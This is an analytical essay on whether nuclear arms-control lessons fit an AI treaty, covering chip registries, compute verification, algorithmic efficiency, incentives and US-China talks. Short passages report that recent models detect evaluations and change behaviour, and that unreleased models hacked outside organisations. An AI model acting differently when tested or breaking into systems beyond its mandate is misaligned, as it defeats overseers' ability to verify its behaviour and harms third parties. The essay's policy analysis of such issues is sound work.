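*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A government with nothing better than GPT-3.5 would have no advantage today, while a government with a single 1945 bomb would still be a nuclear power.

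Gradual gains could still lead to a threshold. If AI systems take over most AI research, the leading country's models could improve the next generation faster than its rivals can match, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Horowitz and Kahn say superintelligence might have this effect but call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. The 2026 open letter from AI company employees shows that people building these systems take the mechanism seriously, though it does not prove that a threshold exists.

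Hendrycks and co-authors, whose work Hatz reviews, already reason as if AI had a threshold. They expect rival powers to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers needed to build it, much as Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. But nobody knows where an AI threshold would be, and a laboratory might not recognise the decisive model until after training it, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

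If AI's value does rise gradually, countries could sacrifice less by limiting AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country that stayed a year behind the AI frontier would keep most of the technology's benefits, whereas one that gave up nuclear weapons lost its own nuclear deterrent. A small breach would also be less urgent, since a model slightly over the limit would be only slightly more powerful than a permitted one.

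### Private companies and copyable models

Governments control nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most frontier AI. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that this gives industry a much larger role in deciding what counts as safe. Private ownership matters less for inspection than for treaty negotiations. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, in Japan for example, and the legal duty falls on the government. But in the 1990s, Belfield recalls, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect.

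Model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A careful stocktaking will reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium, but an inspector will find nothing missing after someone steals a model.

Many developers also publish their weights deliberately. The website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people can run smaller versions on ordinary computers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that one country's restrictions can't contain models that anyone can copy, and may push users towards places with no oversight. Gomes still wants an international institution with functions like the IAEA's, one that would work through safeguards built into chips. Even effective safeguards would do little about older chips already in use.

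### Speed, and the missing Hiroshima

The IAEA's significant quantities have lasted since 1977, partly because the physics of a bomb does not change. Regulators have no such fixed point for AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, that figure would be about 15 times larger after a three-year negotiation. By McNamara's count, it took roughly 25 years from the arrival of nuclear weapons to get a working non-proliferation treaty.

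AI has also had no disaster like the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face a shared danger. Several works in Hatz's review treat this as a serious obstacle. Röhrlich thinks the usual story is too simple when it says that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments did not create the IAEA until 12 years after the bombings.

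The Baruch Plan supports Röhrlich's view. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international body should control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and Boudreaux and co-authors, also in Hatz's review, conclude that it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A shared shock was therefore not enough to produce a treaty, though it did lead governments to agree on what the danger was, which they have not done for AI.

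### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works on AI governance that drew on nuclear history or policy, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations about AI. These criteria probably excluded many short critiques of the analogy, so the 43 included works are not a reliable guide to how many experts accept it.

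Studies that compare AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. The first is how societies govern a powerful new technology in its early years. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He warns AI developers against leaving safety work until the last moment, because rivals would probably be close behind. The second area is international security, where Hendrycks and co-authors, for example, adapt the idea of deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements. Studies in this area often discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most stress the limits of using the IAEA as a model. The fourth and newest area is safety regulation within countries, where some authors want AI developers to prove that risks are below a set limit before they proceed, as nuclear plant operators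 must.

Hatz's main finding is that many of these uses do not require AI to be very similar to nuclear technology. The nuclear field supplies concepts for analysing rivalry, and its failures serve as warnings. It is also useful to discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz also values the history of ambitious nuclear plans because it makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss. That benefit is more doubtful, since a precedent can make an unworkable plan seem respectable, and the boldest plans of the 1940s failed. Horowitz and Kahn would add that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical rules.

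Their objections apply to some lessons from nuclear history much more than to others.

| Lesson from nuclear history | What must also be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Withholding a key input keeps a country from getting the technology | Nobody can replace the input, smuggle enough of it or use it remotely |
| Regular stocktaking reveals a theft | The thief's gain is the owner's loss |
| A country can renounce the weapon and keep the civilian benefits | The dangerous and useful versions are separable |
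| Rivals reject a plan that makes one country's lead permanent | Governments think the technology affects their power |
| Inspectors' findings achieve little if the accused country can veto a response | The treaty relies on a body with the same veto |
| An inspectorate takes years to build | Inspectors need training, equipment and legal access |

The first three lessons depend on the technology, and each is at least partly in doubt for AI. A proposal that relies on one of them needs evidence about chips or models, beyond the success of nuclear safeguards. The other three are about how governments and institutions behave, so they would apply even if AI and nuclear technology had nothing physical in common.

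## Can limits on AI be verified?

Inspectors could probably detect most of today's largest training runs if governments let them in. Smaller runs and misuse of trained models are much harder to detect. Both matter more each year as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early case that the difficulty of verifying limits on AI is manageable. Baker compared the likely obstacles, such as cost, secrecy and a lack of precedents, with those nuclear negotiators had faced, and concluded that with enough preparation, none would be worse than one the negotiators had already overcome. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, and all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their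 long-range ones. Baker therefore recommended starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could strengthen quickly, and developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

Much of that preparation has still not happened. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found plausible solutions to every problem it identified, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested.

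### Nuclear safeguards and their AI counterparts

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods of monitoring or controlling AI chips. A method is "currently deployable" if it already works, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. Other methods need research because they have no working prototype, and a few are speculative. The table applies these ratings to the closest AI counterparts of the main nuclear safeguards.

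| Nuclear safeguard | AI counterpart | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Registry of AI chips | Near-term | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Plant inspections | Data-centre inspections | Deployable | They need many staff and are not continuous |
| Environmental sampling | Monitoring of power use and satellite images | Deployable for finding large sites; near-term for identifying AI work | Small sites |
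| Seals on stored material | Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | They show where a chip is, not what it does |
| Plant operating records | Records of what a cluster computed | Needs research | Nothing yet works at the scale of a frontier training run |

A chip registry like the one in Belfield's plan would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly. However, chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't pick them up.

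Data-centre inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the registry, but they can't tell what the chips are computing by looking at them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test, in which a computer program recognised every site above it and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Power records are less conclusive than environmental samples, because a steady 10-megawatt load could be a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, whereas a particle of highly enriched uranium is strong evidence of enrichment. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

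Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. A slow answer is inconclusive, because the network may have been busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

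The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced chips to be tracked, whether through signals of this kind, inspections or statements from companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately called them feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

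### Checking what a cluster computed

The hardest task is to show what the chips did. In one proposed method, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights during training and records which data it used next. Inspectors later choose a stretch of the training at random and repeat it. If the records are accurate, they should get nearly the same weights that the developer saved at the end of that stretch.

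Inspectors also need to know whether the records cover everything the cluster did. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the cluster's total computing from sensors such as power meters, then comparing it with the declared work. This is the equivalent of the material balance at a nuclear plant:

**unaccounted computing = estimated total − declared work**

Measuring a cluster's computation with sensors has a weakness similar to that of measuring nuclear material at a large reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error can be larger than the quantity inspectors are looking for. Suppose a cluster performs 10²⁶ FLOP in three months and the sensors are accurate to within 10 percent. The uncertainty is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence as well.

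One way inspectors could verify limits on AI is by examining the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record this traffic in a way both sides could trust. The device would work only at clusters the inspectors already knew about.

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running another test on H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results. These tests are useful, but a rack is tiny compared with a frontier cluster.

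Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Data-centre inspection is the important exception, since it suits a treaty well and is available now. Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering, as they can with an IAEA seal.

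### A "significant quantity" of compute

The IAEA's significant quantity tells inspectors how much missing plutonium they should worry about. An AI treaty would need a similar number of chips. Suppose it forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's proposal, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's full speed. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it needs:

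**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips**

Unlike a quantity of plutonium, the number of chips that matters depends on how long they run. Twice as many chips would finish a 90-day training run in 45 days, so the treaty would have to specify how often inspectors visit as well as how many chips matter. Inspectors who visited monthly would see a 90-day run at least twice before it finished.

A cluster of 32,000 such chips uses about 32 megawatts, well above the minimum size that can be found reliably in satellite images. But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls to a third each year, the cluster needed to reach the same ability in 90 days will fall below 10,000 chips, where satellite searches become unreliable, after 13 months, and to about 3,600 chips after two years.

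Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running openly available models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. Treaty drafters would need to know that rate, but the sixtyfold figure depends on subjective weights.

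*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points to a lower rate, which Epoch AI works out as about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. The difference between these rates is enormous after only two years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Chips needed after two years | Threshold needed to cover the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 6,500 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
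| Threefold | *The Price of Progress* | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI | 320 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI | 9 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

Nobody can say which row is right. Epoch AI describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use and tests of AI ability quickly become too easy. After two years, inspectors would be looking for a building if the lowest rate is right, or a machine that fits in a cupboard if the highest is.

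A treaty might slow these efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that an older model design needed 6.3 times as much computing as a modern one in a very small run, but 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger. If new methods help large runs most, a cap on the size of runs would also hold back efficiency, and a small secret run would benefit less than the average figures imply. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, which a cap would not restrict.

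### Why a fixed threshold fails

Over time, a fixed threshold becomes both too strict and too lenient. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that were ordinary when released. Some researchers therefore want the European Union to raise the threshold in its AI Act from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But models with a dangerous ability need less and less computing, so a treaty meant to prevent that ability would have to lower its threshold.

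Starting with a very low threshold would keep the limit effective for only a few more years. In the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the thresholds for an outright ban on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today will need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that will take three years.

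Koopmanschap and Barten also argued that, as the threshold fell, the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of verification to fail, since smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Inspectors could still monitor known data centres, because they can check each chip wherever it is, and track new chips, because so few factories make them.

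This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that checks on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett, who also worked on that draft treaty, considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse.

### What counting chips misses

Even a perfect count of chips would not account for models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training routinely produces many copies. If a government promised to delete a dangerous model, others could not confirm that it had destroyed every copy. Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem and concludes that a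 treaty should prevent dangerous models from being trained.

Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically uses less than 1 percent of the original computing. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 320 chips running for 90 days. Ansari cites a judgement that too many people fine-tune models for regulators to realistically track them all. A large model can also help to train one that needs less computing. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the computing.

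A limit on training also doesn't restrict how much people use the finished model. If each copy ran on eight chips, the 32,000 chips that trained the model could run 4,000 copies at once. Those copies could work on the model's successor if the model were good at AI research. Inspectors would have to find out what the model was doing, and Ansari found almost no methods designed for this.

Chips that companies bought before the treaty pose a more familiar problem, because nuclear inspectors also have to check whether a country's first declaration is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. If these were like the chips in the example, they would amount to about 30 significant quantities today and 280 in two years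 if efficiency triples each year.

These stocks would matter less over time if the treaty tracked every new chip, because old chips break down and fall behind newer ones. But efficiency gains counteract this by letting the same chips train better models each year. Governments therefore have a good reason to start a chip registry before they agree on any limits.

### Testing models instead of counting chips

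A treaty could avoid some of these problems by limiting what models can do rather than how much computing they use. For example, inspectors might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from them.

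A behavioural test that reveals a dangerous ability is strong evidence, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the model may behave differently once people start using it. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because enriched uranium gives the same reading whether or not the measurement is part of an inspection. Behavioural tests could add to the evidence from chips and records, but a treaty that relied on the tests alone would be easy to doubt.

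### Could auditors do the job now?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could verify limits on AI without waiting for new hardware. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of how the company uses its chips, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, and AI systems could help the inspectors search them.

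This would reveal much of what a chip count misses. Inspectors could see whether a company was fine-tuning a model for a forbidden purpose or using thousands of copies to do AI research. They could start with the jobs that used the most computing and ask what each was for. A power meter can't show a job's purpose, and current chips have no trustworthy way to report it.

Advocates of hardware methods worry about a government that is determined to cheat. Employees may lie, and officials may pressure them to. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews because they are available now, but note that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out several levels of assurance for audits. The highest includes short-notice inspections, tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring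 designed to catch deliberate deception. Ansari reports that this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The more serious gap is that inspectors could miss a project outside the companies they visit, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret work outside the buildings it checked. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the declared clusters, and predicts that governments will be able to measure the total number of chips with confidence. That may be possible for chips made in the future, but it is too optimistic for the million or so existing chips that investigators may be unable to trace.

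Auditors are nevertheless the best option for a treaty that starts soon. Frontier training still needs large clusters, only a few companies have them, and a secret project would have to manage without those companies' staff or borrow them unnoticed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists the amount, use and location of computing among the things that people can verify now or soon. A treaty can also use both auditors and hardware. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors and rely on them less as trustworthy devices become available. If training keeps getting more efficient, though, watching a few companies will gradually cover less of the danger.

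### Trade secrets and espionage

An inspector who reads a company's internal records may learn how to build a better model. In this respect AI inspections are more sensitive than most nuclear ones, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to design them. If an AI treaty collapsed, each government would keep what its inspectors had learned.

AI Frontiers replies that inspection would change little because these secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs, companies publish research, and intelligence agencies can bribe staff or break into computers. This argument is the least convincing part of its case. A company can respond to a leak by improving its security, while a treaty would give a rival government lawful and permanent access. The company with the better methods would also give away more than it received.

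Hardware methods could expose less information. Amodo suggests that governments agree on a few narrow claims, such as "these chips are running existing models and not training new ones". Devices would check these claims without revealing model weights, training data or customers' information. When inspectors need to repeat part of a training run, they could use a separate cluster that both sides have examined and trust.

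But both sides also have to trust the monitoring devices. China might reasonably suspect that a monitoring feature in an American chip could be used for spying, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices that both sides inspect before attaching them to the chips. Some proposals would also allow an authority to switch chips off remotely. The IAEA has no such power over reactors, and Ansari expects many governments to reject a remote shutdown power over chips as a threat to their sovereignty.

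Governments have shared very sensitive information before. Baker notes that nearly all countries have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from the United States, China and other countries, begins to examine what the American and Chinese governments could learn about AI from past cooperation.

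Military data centres will probably be the hardest to verify. Neither government is likely to let a rival's inspectors read the records of a cluster that plans military operations, yet a treaty that exempted such clusters would leave an obvious place to carry out forbidden training. Barnett suggests checking these sites from outside, using satellite images, power supplies and chip purchase records. Such evidence could show that a base had far more computing power than its government had declared, but not what the declared chips were doing.

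## What would make states join an AI or data treaty and keep to it?

Even good verification helps only if governments have a reason to accept it. NPT members could expect help with civilian nuclear technology, while countries outside the treaty gradually lost access to nuclear imports. WTO members get access to one another's markets and can lose some of it if they break a promise. An AI or data treaty would also need rewards and penalties that outweighed the gain from staying out or cheating.

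### Are chips a good enough reward?

The closest AI equivalent of a reactor is a supply of advanced chips, which Belfield and O'Keefe would both reserve for countries that join their schemes. That offer would appeal most to countries with no chip factories and no leading AI companies. But few of those countries could train a frontier model anyway, so their promise not to train one would add little. The United States, which designs the leading chips, doesn't need the reward.

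China is the difficult case because it has good reason to want foreign chips but may not need a treaty to get them. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. But President Trump has decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those orders would provide roughly three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The United States can't offer chips its companies already sell to China as a reward for joining a treaty, but it could still make access to later generations conditional on joining.

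Access to AI models is a weaker incentive. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes free, downloadable models as a centrepiece of China's AI strategy. A country satisfied with these models has little reason to admit inspectors in return for access to a somewhat better American one.

Safety research would be easier to share. The Center wants both governments to publish their latest work on keeping AI systems under control, because a country that keeps a better method to itself only makes an accident elsewhere more likely. A country therefore loses little by sharing this research, but the research is a poor reward for signing a treaty, because the country has no reason to withhold it from those that refuse.

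Any scheme based on chips could look like a club of powerful countries, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did to many importing countries. The main chip suppliers are the United States and its partners, so China would probably see a scheme they ran as an attempt to hold it back. The United States already leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, and China has launched a rival group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Poorer countries could get better terms by playing the two groups against each other, but this would weaken any safety conditions. If one group insisted on inspections, the other could offer its technology without them. Nuclear exporters had a similar problem until they adopted a common rule in 1992.

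### Why equal retaliation suits data better than AI

Suppose two countries have a data-flow treaty worth 10 units a year to each. One then passes a data-localisation law that shuts out foreign cloud companies. Its own companies gain 2 units a year, and the other country loses 5. The other country then withdraws benefits equal to its loss, as under WTO rules.

Suppose the same countries also have a treaty limiting AI training, again worth 10 units a year to each. One secretly trains a system that gives it a decisive lead, worth 500 units a year, at the other's expense.

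| Units a year | Data-flow treaty | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater's gain | 2 | 500 |
| Other country's loss | 5 | 500 |
| Retaliation | 5, equal to the loss | 10, the treaty's whole value |
| Net result for the cheater | −3 | +490 |

Retaliation works in the data example because the law costs foreign companies more than it gives local ones, but it takes time. If the case lasts two and a half years, the cheater gains 5 units before retaliation starts and then loses 3 a year, so it is worse off after about four years. That should deter a government that expects to trade for decades, though perhaps not one that faces an election next year. A government that fears espionage may also value the law at far more than 5 units and accept the retaliation.

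In the AI example, the injured country can't impose a penalty equal to its loss, because the loss is 50 times what it can withdraw. It could also cut off ordinary trade, but a country with a decisive lead might be able to prevent even that. The treaty would therefore have to stop the training run before it succeeded. If the chance of doing so is *p*, and a cheater who is caught gains nothing and pays a penalty, cheating is a bad bet only when:

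**p × penalty > (1 − p) × 500**

Inspectors would need a better than 98 percent chance of catching the run in time if the penalty were 10, but only a better than 50 percent chance if it were 500. Governments can therefore compensate for imperfect inspections with larger penalties, but only if a potential cheater believes they will impose them, and North Korea's experience gives it some reason to doubt that.

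The figure of 500 is an assumption. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's military value grows gradually, a state would gain much less from one illegal training run, and ordinary trade penalties might deter it.

### Is restraint rational?

Whether Martin and Kelly are right that mutual restraint is rational for the United States and China depends on how each government values the possible outcomes. Two standard games from game theory differ in how the players value these outcomes. The table shows one country's payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

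| Choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Stag hunt: rival restrains | Stag hunt: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, although both would get 4 if they held back. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) sees AI companies and governments as facing this dilemma, while *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the comparison.

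An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI rivalry to a stag hunt instead. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Similarly, if one country restrains itself, the other does better to do the same, and neither then has a reason to change course. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither country gains by restraining itself alone.

The games differ only in the payoff from racing alone. A government that expects to win the race safely would put it at 5. If the same government thinks it might lose control of the system, and values that outcome at −20, any chance of losing control above 4 percent would bring the expected payoff from racing below 4. Restraint would then be better as long as the rival also holds back.

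A state that races alone could also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, even if such power was not technically possible. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use AI to threaten others.

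Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore plausible if both governments take these dangers seriously. But even in a stag hunt, a government that distrusts its rival should race. With the numbers in the table, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the same point without numbers and proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust.

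In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a reason to race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence of Chinese restraint could change the American government's decision if it sees the situation as a stag hunt, but not if it sees a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever China does.

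### Could the AI punish the cheater?

Manheim wants a penalty larger than the cheater's gain, and suggests that a future superintelligence might impose it. Countries and companies would declare publicly that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence deserves such a penalty. The superintelligence would probably learn of the declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it might refuse to reward its makers for cheating, or even punish them. A government thinking of cheating would have to consider that it might gain nothing even if it succeeded.

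The government might escape this deterrent by building a system that simply follows its orders. Manheim accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be self-defeating, because the makers could not trust a system built to disregard promises. A government might well disagree and see obedience as the whole purpose of the project. Nobody can test the deterrent in advance. The declaration would take almost no effort, so it could accompany a treaty, but it could not replace penalties that governments impose themselves. Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives a little.

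### Negotiate now, or build a lead first?

McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, thinks serious negotiations with China would fail at present. When the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire points out that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. China's leaders have not been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union quickly agreed on a crisis hotline and a partial test ban.

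McGuire therefore recommends tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 to 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on the United States, and fear of being caught would make it less likely to cheat.

The history of arms control gives this plan mixed support. According to Mahmood, every bilateral agreement on strategic weapons was made either between rough equals or after one side concluded it could not win. McGuire aims for the second situation. But Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They would use the threat of throttling China to get an agreement that restrains both countries.

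A 2025 essay in Lawfare takes almost the opposite view to McGuire, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are, because both would then get the most powerful AI at about the same time and the balance of power would hold. If Patell and Guest are right, trying to widen the gap could also provoke the conflict a treaty is supposed to prevent. Widening it poses a practical problem too. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in the eventual talks, and the United States would have little reason to accept limits on itself once it was two years ahead.

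McGuire wrote before the two presidents' summit in May 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their unreleased models had hacked outside organisations, which may have changed China's interests. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party now fears losing power to an uncontrollable AI, most likely an American one. Before the September talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions that many observers took to be the government's: the United States should distinguish real security threats from mere competition, and should first show that its rules apply equally to its own companies.

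Those conditions could be a delaying tactic, but they leave room for a deal that binds both sides. McGuire is probably right that China won't accept limits that keep it behind, but that doesn't mean a larger American lead would make China more willing to agree.

### How many countries have to agree?

A treaty has the most authority when every country signs it, but a consensus rule lets any one of them block it. If each of the WTO's 166 members independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that none would object would be about 19 percent.

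It is better to start a data treaty with a small group and let it grow. Its members benefit from trading with one another even if large economies stay out, and other countries have more reason to join as the group expands. The group that promised not to charge customs duties on one another's electronic transmissions has already grown this way.

This works less well for limits on frontier AI. If 60 countries agreed but the United States and China did not, the most dangerous training could continue. An AI treaty could begin with those two, but it would need both from the start. As training became cheaper, other countries would matter more, and they would then be asked to accept rules they had not helped to write.

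Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, think a global AI treaty is unlikely and want willing countries to try out AI rules in trade agreements first. They found 18 agreements with provisions on AI. The first to include a separate article on AI was the 2020 digital trade agreement between Australia and Singapore. In most of these provisions, governments agree only to "endeavour" to cooperate, so Kushe and Mugdha would add deadlines for making them binding.

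They also suggest using these agreements to share computing power, anonymised data and testing tools with countries with young AI industries. Governments would have to give notice before imposing new controls on chip exports, except in urgent national security cases. That exception would cover many of the controls that most worry importing countries. Trade agreements could still be a good way to standardise audits and incident reports, but trading partners are unlikely to use them to limit each other's most advanced models.

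### Can consensus keep up with AI?

A body that needs consensus for every technical change would probably be too slow. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold that ministers review every two years will be nine times too high by the time they meet. In Yaoundé, trade ministers could not agree whether to extend a one-sentence promise for two years or about four.

Perry World House thinks people often overstate the problem of how fast AI changes. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement on military uses of AI would not become obsolete within months. This reasoning holds up well for rules such as those on human control of weapons, but not for a limit on training runs, which depends directly on the latest methods.

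Negotiators could put the numbers in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty's main text. Kushe and Mugdha propose letting a joint committee of the member countries update technical annexes and definitions. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further by letting a two-thirds majority tighten an existing limit for everyone if the parties can't reach consensus. The United States and China might not accept being outvoted on AI, given how strongly the American government objected to WTO judges creating new obligations.

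A treaty could instead change what happens when members fail to agree. The training threshold might fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the members voted to keep it. Similarly, the 2015 Iran deal allowed UN sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic reduction in the threshold would let each government keep its veto without letting it freeze the rules, although the members would still have to guess the right rate in advance.

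### What governments have promised so far

Diplomacy on AI moved quickly in the autumn of 2026 but produced no binding limits. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yicai Global reports in *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) that by early November the two governments had held a first round and made the talks a regular arrangement.

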